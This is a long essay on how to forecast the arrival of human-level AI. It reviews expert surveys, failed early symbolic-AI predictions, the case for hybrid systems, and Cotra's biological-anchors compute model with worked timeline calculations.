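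In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up existing approaches would produce AGI, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. This seems to contradict the forecasters. The association surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. Of the 475 people who replied, 67% were from academia and 19% from corporate research, and about 20% were students.

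The AAAI respondents' answer is compatible with the Metaculus forecasters' 95% chance for deep learning because the two groups were asked different questions. The AAAI respondents judged whether scaling up current approaches would be enough, while the Metaculus forecasters judged what the first AGI would be based on. Someone who expects a neural network that learns in a new way, or one combined with a symbolic component, can answer "unlikely" to the first question and 95% to the second. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects scaling without rejecting neural networks. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that nobody will reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). The AAAI question covered current approaches in general, not only language models, as The Decoder's headline suggests.

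The meaning of "scaling up" has also become less clear. By early 2025, developers were training language models by trial and error to reason through problems at length. Respondents might disagree about whether this counts as scaling a current approach or as a new method. The 76% figure is therefore a reason to doubt forecasts that assume only larger training runs, but it is weak evidence against the neural-network route as a whole.

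AAAI (2025) also asked what minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques a system would need to reach human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least 50%, including 24.8% who said 75% or more. The other 38.2% said 25% or less. Taken literally, these answers mean that most respondents expected human-level reasoning to require systems that are at least half symbolic, which would be surprising after a decade of success for neural networks.

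There are good reasons not to read it so literally. Only slightly over 55% of the 475 respondents, or about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning, and 79% of those said the topic was relevant to their own research. The 61.8% is therefore about 160 people, a third of the full sample, drawn mostly from researchers with a professional interest in reasoning. It is also hard to say what a percentage of techniques means. In AlphaGo, for example, one could count lines of code, computing time or the playing strength lost when the search is switched off, and get three different percentages. Respondents also do not seem to have had strict formal logic in mind, since only 23.7% said that reasoning must use a formal system and a solver, and only 37.4% required guaranteed correctness.

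The result was clearer for the integration of learning and reasoning, which 76.9% rated as very important. Like the AGI-09 participants sixteen years earlier, most wanted to combine methods. The two surveys differ in their use for forecasting, though, because respondents who call a combination important for research aren't predicting that it will produce the first human-level system.

### What a sound question would ask

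Some of Müller and Bostrom's respondents saw these problems at the time. In PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, one wanted a box for machine learning in general instead of neural networks. Another had in mind a mixture of logic, swarms and evolution but found no way to say so. A third would have preferred to describe the most probable research scenario and place the major breakthroughs on a timeline.

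A question that avoids the faults of the earlier surveys could read:

> If a machine one day carries out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, what probability would you give to each of these descriptions of the first such machine, with the total adding up to 100%: (a) a trained neural network that needs no symbolic component to reach this level; (b) a trained network combined with a symbolic component, where neither would reach this level alone; (c) a system of explicit rules and search, without a trained network; (d) an emulation of a particular human brain; (e) something else?

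Because the answers must add up to 100%, they can be read as probabilities. Hybrids are a separate category, and the test for whether a system belongs there is whether it would still reach the target with a component removed. Brain-inspired networks count under (a) because they do not copy a particular brain. Organisers could first ask respondents to classify a few existing programs, including AlphaGo, to check whether they all understand the categories in the same way.

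Answering this question requires assuming that such a machine will be built, so the survey should include a separate question about how likely that is. Respondents who think it is impossible can then say so instead of choosing an answer they don't believe.

Respondents should also give a date for each route on the assumption that the others fail, because a route's chance of arriving first is a poor guide to that date. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) was November 2073, although emulation's chance of being the first route was put at only 1.3%. The two figures are consistent if most forecasters expect another route to succeed well before 2073. Someone who saw only the 1.3% might conclude that emulation is nearly impossible, when it may just be slower.

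Finally, the sample should include people who know the technologies and research each route depends on, and the organisers should publish the results by field. For emulation, the sample should include neuroscientists and brain-imaging specialists, and far more of them than the three biologists and neuroscientists among Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents.

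## Estimating arrival by symbolic AI

Of the three routes, symbolic AI has the longest record of dated forecasts, and most of the deadlines passed decades ago. Several of its founders expected machines to match people within ten to thirty years. Those dates were all too early, but some of the predicted achievements came later, mostly through neural networks but in a few cases through symbolic methods.

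### What the founders predicted

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had helped write one of the first programs that could find proofs in logic. In their joint address *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted four achievements within ten years. Simon delivered it on 14 November 1957, so the ten years ended in November 1967. The table adds later forecasts by Simon and by Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT.

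| Forecast | Deadline | At the deadline | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Missed; programs played like amateurs | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Missed | A logic program proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: critics find considerable aesthetic value in a computer's music | 1967 | No agreed verdict | Depends on which critics one asks |
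| Simon and Newell, 1957: most theories in psychology are programs or statements about programs | 1967 | Missed | True of part of cognitive psychology |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Missed | Unmet, most clearly for physical work |
| Minsky, 1967: the problem of AI is "substantially solved" within a generation | 1992–97, if a generation is 25 to 30 years | Missed | Neural networks do much of what he had in mind |
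| Attributed to Minsky, 1970: a machine has the general intelligence of an average human | 1973–78 | Missed | Minsky denied saying it |

The chess and theorem predictions came true after about forty years instead of ten, both through broadly symbolic methods. Deep Blue searched through possible moves and evaluated positions by criteria that people had largely written. It relied far more on raw speed than Simon and Newell had intended, and Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) points out that it needed many doublings of computing power. A program using only logical inference proved the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra since the 1930s. These two cases don't justify multiplying other forecasts by four, because they are the predictions that eventually succeeded.

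Simon never conceded that he had been wrong. When a philosopher asked him for a reference to the chess prediction, he answered that he regarded all four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). That is defensible if the point was the direction of research, but the dates would have badly misled anyone who planned around them.

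Simon's forecast of machines able to do "any work that a man can do" is harder to interpret. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2001) gives the deadline as 1985, which fits Simon's 1965 book, but he had already written the sentence in 1960 with a deadline of twenty years, or 1980. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. Simon went on to list jobs in which people would keep a comparative advantage, such as work in rough surroundings and face-to-face services. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at every job, so the list does not weaken the technical claim. It does mean that Simon's machines would meet Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI but not that of AI Impacts, which requires machines to be cheaper than people at every task.

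In 1967, Minsky was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm. By 1982, according to American Heritage, he was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

The most extreme forecast of the period is probably not genuine. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quotes Minsky as expecting average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Other researchers supposedly thought this too optimistic and asked for fifteen. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal when the article appeared and later called the quotation made up. The article's errors give good reason to believe him. It misspells the robot's name, calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and, according to Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, describes a demonstration that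 never took place. MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* is also far more sober, and describes using many different kinds of knowledge in one system as the central unsolved problem.

This doesn't mean Minsky was a cautious forecaster. He later said that he had shared John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take from four to four hundred years, but the earliest evidence Muehlhauser could find for this dates from 1981. Anyone compiling a data set of old forecasts should use the 1967 statement and mark both the 1970 statement and the "15 years" as disputed, since they rest on the same reporter's word.

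Some forecasters changed their dates over time. The mathematician I. J. Good, who did not tie his forecasts to symbolic programs, guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosive development of science in 1978. In 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his earlier date.

### Extrapolating from first successes

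Simon and Newell explained that they had reached their predictions by projecting forward from the speed of recent research. They listed existing programs that found proofs, played fair checkers, designed small electric motors, or told the letter A from the letter O, and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music. They admitted that successful examples were "still very few".

This method assumes that hard problems are larger versions of the easy ones. In 1982, *Fortune* magazine called this the "first-step fallacy". Early researchers were especially prone to it because many believed that understanding great chess playing would reveal the core of human intellect. On that view, progress in chess was equal progress towards everything else. Deep Blue later showed that a machine could beat the world chess champion without being able to do anything else.

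Armstrong and Sotala compared 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and could not distinguish experts' predictions from non-experts', or from predictions that had already failed. However, Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 individual forecasts in a related collection came from just three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who met in the 1990s, and the guests of one interview series. The collection is therefore weak evidence of what ordinary AI researchers believed. According to AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism*, Michie's poll suggests that most of them had given up the early optimism by 1972.

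### Counting the knowledge to be entered

A forecaster can also estimate how much knowledge a machine needs and how fast people can write it down. In 1950, Turing supposed that a program able to pass for a human in conversation would need about a billion binary digits, and he produced about a thousand a day. At that rate, the program would take a million days of work, or sixty programmers working for fifty years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks converts this to 3,000 programmer-years, which is tiny by the standards of many modern software systems. Since projects of that size have become common without producing a thinking machine, a shortage of programmers cannot have been the main obstacle. Turing wanted a faster method and proposed building a simple "child machine" that people would teach.

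Cyc, the largest attempt to write down common sense, came with a similar calculation. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 at a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. In 1986 he estimated that Cyc would need 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Spread over the ten years planned for the project, that is 35 people, each writing about 714 rules a year, or three per working day:

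years needed = rules needed ÷ (staff × rules per person per year) = 250,000 ÷ (35 × 714) = 10

Lenat expected people to enter knowledge into Cyc by hand only until it contained enough to learn the rest by reading ordinary text. He hoped to reach that point in the mid-1990s.

By 1994 Cyc held about a million assertions, four times the planned number of rules, but still could not learn by reading on its own. By 2017, after more than 1,000 person-years of work, it held about 24.5 million, 98 times the planned number. Cycorp, the company that took over the project, sold Cyc for specialised uses, but Cyc never came close to general human competence.

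The error was in the number of rules needed, not the speed of the staff. The 2017 figures work out at up to 24,500 assertions per person-year, more than thirty times the planned rate. This overstates their speed, because many assertions are simple facts and software helped to enter them, but even after a generous discount they were ahead of schedule. With the original staff and pace, one million rules would take 40 years instead of 10, and 24.5 million would take 980. Nobody had an independent way to find the right number, so the formula could produce almost any date.

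### Why the estimates failed

The number of possibilities a program must search grows very quickly as it looks further ahead, a problem known as the combinatorial explosion. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so a program that examines every line of play d moves deep, counting each player's moves separately, must consider about 35^d positions. That is 1.5 million positions at four moves deep and 2.3 trillion at eight. If computing speed doubles every two years, each extra move of depth takes about ten years of hardware progress, because a factor of 35 is 5.1 doublings.

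In 1961 Minsky did not rule out that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas if it had a larger memory. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 smartphone does arithmetic about 2.9 million times as fast. In a plain search of chess moves, that speedup adds only about four moves of depth (ln 2,900,000 ÷ ln 35 = 4.2). Pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot change the decision, can at best double the depth for the same effort. Search eventually succeeded at chess because the rules are fixed and the board is small, but most practical problems don't come with a list of legal moves.

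Hand-written knowledge avoids some of this search by telling the program where to look, but it is brittle. A program with the rule "birds fly" will be wrong about penguins until somebody adds an exception, and it will then need more exceptions for caged and injured birds. Cyc's builders had to divide its knowledge into separate contexts, because a statement true in a novel or a legal code may be false elsewhere. Each new rule can therefore create work instead of reducing it. The expert systems of the 1980s avoided this difficulty by encoding specialists' rules for a single narrow task. One of them, R1, configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986.

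Much human knowledge is also hard to write down because people do not know that they have it. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, quotes the MIT researchers Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who say of pattern recognition that the basis on which a man classifies what he sees is often "unknown even to himself". Common sense raises the same problem. In Darrach's article, Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert says that a machine needs a page of instructions to understand that Mary, who had a little lamb, didn't have it for lunch. The quotation may be no more reliable than the others, but it describes Cyc's difficulty well. A count of the rules that experts can state will leave out what they never thought to mention.

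### Dreyfus, Lighthill and the replies

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made several of these points before most of the deadlines had passed. The RAND Corporation, where Newell and Simon had worked, hired him to assess their programs. His report "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" concluded that the programs could solve certain types of problem but gave no insight into intelligence itself (Brey 2001). According to the New York Review of Books, Dreyfus rejected the principle that getting from simple problems to complex ones takes only more of the same. He argued that people rely on a dim awareness of what might matter, a sense of which approach looks promising, and a tolerance for ambiguity, none of which programmers could put into rules.

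Newell and Simon vigorously criticised Dreyfus's 1965 report. Papert drafted a long rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, with a chapter headed "Liars?" on whether Simon had hidden unexpected difficulties. Critics also enjoyed pointing out that Dreyfus, who had belittled chess programs, lost to one in 1967. His defeat was a fair answer to his remarks about chess, but not to his argument about moving from simple problems to complex ones. Muehlhauser expected the report to be poor, but after reading it he concluded that Dreyfus had been largely right, for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers hardly replied to the report, and often misrepresented it when they did.

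Dreyfus's argument has held up for digital computers with hand-written rules, but not for digital computers in general. He often made the broader claim when he meant the narrower one. He thought progress on the remaining problems would have to wait for a different sort of machine, for which the brain was the only model. Neural networks borrow loosely from the brain, but they run on ordinary digital hardware, so a forecaster who took his broader claim literally would not have predicted them.

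Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, took a similar but milder position in 1961. He argued that a computer can imitate a process only if somebody can describe it exactly, and that nobody could do this for the brain. He suspected that pattern recognition and translation would need machines in which many components share each function. At the same event, McCarthy told another sceptic, John Pierce of Bell Labs, that his view was static because he was judging by the computers of the day. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and got no useful answer. McCarthy was right that computers would improve enormously, but that was no reason to expect intelligent machines soon.

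The most damaging criticism in Britain came from James Lighthill, an applied mathematician who reviewed the field for the Science Research Council in 1973. He argued that researchers had underestimated the combinatorial explosion, and that programs that worked on toy problems failed on realistic ones. The British government then ended support for AI research in all but two universities. McCarthy replied that the field had recognised the explosion from the beginning and judged every new program by how well it coped with it. Both could be right, since researchers knew about the problem but the forecasts that gave dates in the 1950s and 1960s made no allowance for it.

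### Whether anyone still gives a date

Apparently nobody now publishes a date for human-level AI built purely from hand-written symbols. Such dates had already become rare during the boom in expert systems, which focused on profitable tools for narrow tasks. The collection that Muehlhauser examined has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated computing power. The 21.3% who chose logic-based systems in Müller and Bostrom's survey were not predicting that such systems would reach human-level AI alone. Even Lenat, shortly before his death in 2023, wrote a paper with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus on combining Cyc with language models.

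The sensible estimate for the purely symbolic route is a low probability and no median arrival year. To justify a date, its supporters would need to show that performance on unfamiliar questions rises steadily as rules are added, then extrapolate that curve to a human score. People usually quote the number of assertions in Cyc, but that number doesn't measure performance on unfamiliar questions.

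Language models could revive symbolic AI. They can write rules much faster than Lenat's staff could, and might produce a rule base large enough to work without the models. The finished system would be purely symbolic, but its arrival date would depend on progress in neural networks, so the history of hand-written systems would be little help in predicting it.

### The case for hybrid systems

Advocates of hybrids think neural networks and symbolic systems fail in different ways and can compensate for each other's weaknesses. Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training data, while a symbolic rule, such as the procedure for multiplication, works for every case it covers, including new ones. He therefore wants systems that learn from data and reason over explicit symbols and stored knowledge. Most respondents to the AAAI survey also favoured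 this combination.

Ben Goertzel, one of the organisers of the AGI-09 survey, designs complete architectures. In *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Rathi (2022) describes Goertzel's CogPrime architecture as an attempt to identify the mind's central processes and reproduce each of them in software. Rathi considers this the most promising approach, and reports Goertzel's view that purely symbolic designs tend to be weak at learning, creativity and some forms of memory.

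In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk on reaching the singularity, a runaway advance in machine intelligence, in ten years "if we really, really try". In 2024 he called human-level AI plausible within three to eight years (2027 to 2032) and expected much more capable machines within a few years of that. His 2024 estimate is based partly on the progress of large language models, so it is not purely a forecast for his own design.

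Marcus mostly predicts dates by which human-level AI will not have arrived. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet of $100,000 that it would not exist by the end of 2029. He named five tests, and Musk would win if AI passed any three. One was to turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form that a computer can check. The manuscripts formalised in Lean, mentioned in the first section, suggest that AI may pass this test well before his deadline.

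The best evidence for hybrids comes from games, mathematics and programming. AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with its search and 3,055 without it on the Elo scale used for chess and Go, which implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, whose network writes proofs for Lean to check, and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Their score was enough for a silver medal. In AlphaEvolve, from 2025, language models propose changes to a program, and an automatic test decides which changes to keep. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method from 1969.

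But general language models soon caught up in mathematics. At the 2025 Olympiad, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and reached the gold-medal standard. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker. Olympiad officials graded Google's answers, while OpenAI chose former medallists to grade its own. Harmonic's system, which writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five. A symbolic component was therefore not necessary at this level, although it made the proofs easier to trust.

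The mathematical manuscripts of 2026 support the case for hybrids if the network needed Lean's error reports to find a proof, but they are evidence of what a network can do alone if Lean only confirmed arguments the network had already found.

### When a tool makes a network a hybrid

Many language models can now write a short program, run it and use the result. Marcus argued in 2025 that this had vindicated hybrids of neural networks and symbolic AI, because models such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 did much better with tools. xAI reported that Grok 4 scored about 25% without tools and 39% with them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. However, the tools included web search, which supplies information but does no symbolic reasoning. Testing Marcus's claim would require turning off code execution while leaving search on.

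Under the stricter test from the previous section, a system is a hybrid only if it falls short of the target without its symbolic part. AlphaGo Zero is a hybrid by this test if the target is to beat the best human players. If the target is a gold medal, a language model that wins one without a proof checker does not become a hybrid when someone adds one. If any call to a calculator were enough, nearly every leading AI product would already be a hybrid, and the prediction that hybrids will arrive first could not turn out wrong.

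The estimated date for a hybrid system depends mostly on whether its symbolic part already exists. Programming languages and proof checkers do, so a system that combines them with a neural network can arrive as soon as the network is good enough, and a forecaster can use the evidence for neural networks almost unchanged. If human-level AI needs a way of joining learning and reasoning that nobody has invented yet, the estimate must include the time to invent it, which is hard to predict from progress in training networks. Marcus and Goertzel both argue for hybrids, but Marcus stresses what is still missing, while Goertzel thinks most of the parts already exist. This explains much of the difference between their dates.

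In a companion study, Muehlhauser (2016) argues that it is probably easier to forecast what machines will be able to do than how they will do it, because people pay for results more than for any particular method. For example, they will pay for a machine that proves theorems whether or not it contains a proof checker. A forecast should therefore first estimate when the capability will arrive, then use a stated rule to divide the probability between networks and hybrids.

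## Estimating arrival by neural networks from computing power

Training a neural network takes an amount of computation that people can count, and the amount they can afford has grown steadily for decades. A forecaster who knew how much it takes to train a human-level network could extend the growth curve and read off a year. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. The method has four steps:

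1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does each second.
2. Convert this into the computation it would take to train a network of similar ability.
3. Project how much computation the largest developers will be able to afford each year, allowing for better algorithms.
4. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the requirement.

The second step is the hardest, and early forecasters left it out.

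### From the brain's speed to a date

The roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg directly compared the speed of computers with the number of operations the brain does per second. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. In about 2000, Kurzweil and Legg both predicted the late 2020s. Bostrom's 1998 paper relied on the same comparison to argue that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century.

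Kurzweil's estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain differ by a factor of 1,000, depending on the level of detail. In 2005, as Rathi reports, he estimated that signals cross the brain's synapses (the connections between neurons) 10^16 times a second, and that each crossing takes about 1,000 calculations to model. Emulating every component would therefore take 10^19 calculations per second. He thought 10^16 would be enough to reproduce what each brain region does, and expected computers to reach that speed by 2020. In 2021 the fastest supercomputer, Fugaku, ran at about 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is 49 times the lower estimate and a twentieth of the higher one.

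Rathi counts this as a successful prediction, and it was for the lower figure. But Fugaku did not think like a person, because nobody had a program that would make it do so. A brain-sized network is useless until training has found the right connection strengths, which takes far more computation than running the finished network for a second.

The usual modern estimate of the brain's computing power is 10^15 FLOP/s, the central value in a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second, or 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 signals per second in total. If modelling one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, modelling all of them takes 10^13 to 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The central value is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, but the top of the range is 20,000 times the bottom.

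### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, added the training step. TAI stands for transformative AI, which in her report means AI that could raise the growth of the world economy from about 3% to about 30% a year. That is a demanding economic target, and it is not the same as HLMI or superintelligence. Her main formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × N

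F is the computation the network uses to do what a person does in one second. Cotra set it at 10^16 FLOP, ten times the estimate for the brain, to allow for less efficient designs. N is the number of training examples, which depends on the number of connection strengths, or parameters, in the network. She put the number of parameters at about 3 × 10^14 and estimated that doubling it raises the number of examples by roughly 74%.

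Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, describes H, the "effective horizon length", as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the system has made it better or worse. This is about a second's worth of text when a network learns to predict the next word, but might be months of experience per example when it learns to plan a long project. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and used three versions, with medians of 32 seconds, 9 hours and 1 year. For the middle version, 10^16 FLOP per second × 32,000 seconds × about 10^14 examples gives 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

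She also tried three other comparisons, or anchors, and gave each of the six a probability of being the right guide:

| Anchor | Basis of the requirement | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain up to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Formula with H of about 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes (7.5 × 10^8), with H of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
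| Medium-horizon network | Formula with H of about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Formula with H of about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 32 years, does 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because networks need much more experience than people do. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from the equivalent of about 100 human lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, from 10,000 lifetimes of play. She then ruled out, or gave less probability to, amounts of computation that companies could already afford, since they would probably have built transformative AI if those amounts were enough. This raised the median to 10^28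 FLOP.

To estimate the computation done over the course of evolution, Cotra multiplied 10^16 seconds by 10^25 FLOP/s. Almost all of that computation happens in tiny animals such as nematode worms. There are about 10^21 of them, each doing perhaps 10,000 FLOP/s.

The genome anchor is based on the assumption that training only has to find as much information as evolution stored in human DNA. Cotra tested this assumption by applying it to a mouse-sized network. If it were right, training such a network to pick up a new video game in about an hour would have cost only a few million dollars in 2020. Researchers had tried and failed to build networks that learn new games quickly, so she gave the anchor little weight.

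To project how much computing would be affordable, she assumed that the largest training run of 2025 would cost about $1 billion, that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, and that spending would eventually level off at 1% of the largest economy's output. The result, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

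By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. This was partly because she had adopted an easier target, automating most AI research, which she thought would be enough because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest of science. She also thought that training on short examples might produce such systems. She has since given a median of 2031 or 2032 for an even easier milestone, so her successive dates overstate how much her view of the technology has changed.

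### Working out a date

The last two steps need only one formula. If C is the computation in today's largest training run, R is the requirement and g is the yearly growth factor, then:

years until the requirement is met = ln(R ÷ C) ÷ ln(g)

The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If superhuman AI requires a run of 10^30 FLOP, the largest run must grow by a factor of 2,000. If the computing used for the largest run grows fivefold a year, that would take about 4.7 years (ln 2,000 ÷ ln 5).

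Better algorithms shorten the wait, because they get the same result from less computation. If they improve threefold a year, "effective" computing power grows by a factor of 5 × 3 = 15 a year, and the wait falls to 2.8 years. By then the developer would have about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which would achieve as much as 10^30 FLOP with the algorithms of 2025.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from 2026, gives growth rates that John Crox took from Epoch AI in 2025. Computing for the largest run grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve 3.0-fold, for a combined factor of 10.7 before rounding. The table gives the wait in years from mid-2025:

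| Requirement with 2025 algorithms | Computing grows 5× | 5×, algorithms 3× | Computing grows 3.6× (Epoch) | 3.6×, algorithms 3× (Epoch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 FLOP | 4.7 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| 10^33 FLOP | 9.0 | 5.4 | 11.3 | 6.1 |
| 10^36 FLOP | 13.3 | 7.9 | 16.7 | 9.0 |

With Epoch's combined rate, the three requirements give dates in 2028, 2031 and 2034, so a thousandfold increase in the requirement adds only about three years. Leaving out algorithmic progress delays the dates by three to eight years.

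Cotra's figures are based on the algorithms of 2020, so they need correcting before they are used in this formula. Threefold improvement each year for five years reduces the compute needed for training by a factor of 243, so her medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP becomes about 1.2 × 10^32 with the algorithms of 2025. At Epoch's combined rate, developers would reach it in 5.2 years, or late 2030. Without the correction, the estimated date would be 2033.

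### Why the 2020 estimate was so late

The medium-horizon anchor alone gives a date two decades before Cotra's original median. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the difference to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She and Tom Davidson, who later extended her model, expected effective computing power to grow 3.6-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold. They were nearly right about spending and prices, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, whereas Epoch's figure is 200%. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall in expected growth.

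Cotra's main evidence was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained image-recognition networks from different years until each matched AlexNet, a network from 2012. The best 2019 design needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise directly for a system that nobody has built. Later research suggested faster progress instead, because algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet was easy by 2019.

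She had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model. The pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist raised this at the time, though his main complaint was that the forecast depended on computing continuing to get cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such rates instead of ranges. A range wide enough to include threefold progress would have given early dates a higher probability than the model's roughly 10%.

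When Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's version of the model, the estimated date for AGI moved to 2030. Sarma and colleagues also report that updated models give dates around 2030, but they appear to be citing Crox's analysis rather than an independent result.

### Whether the brain is relevant at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, rejected this approach in an essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He saw no reason for the computation used by brains or evolution to match what an AI needs. He also expected the decisive advance to be a new kind of method, which assuming a steady rate of algorithmic improvement would not account for. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the aeroplane, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could build in 1920.

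He also proposed a test, quoted in *Bio Anchors*, a page of extracts from the earlier Astral Codex Ten post. If ten years of algorithmic progress only reduce the computing power needed by a fixed factor, the methods of 2006 should be able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo. This seems very unlikely, because in 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks with many layers. The factor of 8 to 16 assumes slow algorithmic progress. At Epoch's rate it would be about 59,000, which makes the test easier to pass, but it is still doubtful that the methods of 2006 could have used so much computing power well.

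In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful. He thought the anchors show roughly how early and how late transformative AI could plausibly arrive, even if they can't identify the year. This is a good defence of the low end, because training runs well above 10^24 FLOP have happened and their results are known.

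The high end is less secure. The evolution anchor includes only the computation in nervous systems, but evolution also needed an environment. Simulating a rich enough one could take more computation than simulating the animals. The high end also depends on training methods being able to use that much computation, which nobody has tested.

Yudkowsky expected AI well before 2050, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because people would find something better. So far he has been right about the date but wrong about the reason. Astral Codex Ten concludes that deep learning is succeeding quickly, without the kind of shift he described. Progress has remained smooth enough to measure in effective computing power, as Cotra assumed.

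### Whether anyone can know the requirement

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra's combined distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. At Epoch's combined rate, 20 orders of magnitude correspond to about 19 years of growth, but at 3.6-fold a year they correspond to 36. The uncertainty is therefore tolerable for a forecast only if growth stays fast.

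Much of the range comes from H, which nobody has measured. Cotra considered a network that learns skills lasting from one second to 32 years. In one of her models, a fixed share of the training goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80%, and 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long, if it is 20%. No evidence available in 2020 favoured one share over the other.

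A 2022 finding exposed a further weakness in Cotra's method. Researchers found that developers had been training networks that were too large on too little data, and that a smaller network trained on more data performed better for the same amount of computation. This reduced the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, so it should have moved the estimated date earlier. But Cotra's method sets the size of the network from the brain and then calculates how much data a network of that size needs. The new rule raised the data requirement, and with it the computation, so the date moved later. Starting from a target level of performance instead of a target size would have moved it earlier.

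These problems affect the median less than one might expect. Astral Codex Ten reports that dropping every anchor except the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes it, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. This stability isn't evidence that the middle anchor is right. AI Futures Project now sets the requirement from the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, which avoids the comparison with the brain.

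### Limits on money, chips, power and data

If Epoch's growth rates continued unchanged, training runs would reach even the evolution anchor by about 2037. At the prices Cotra projected, such a run would cost roughly $140 trillion, more than the world economy now produces in a year. Growth would have to slow before then, so the growth rates deserve at least as much scrutiny as the anchors.

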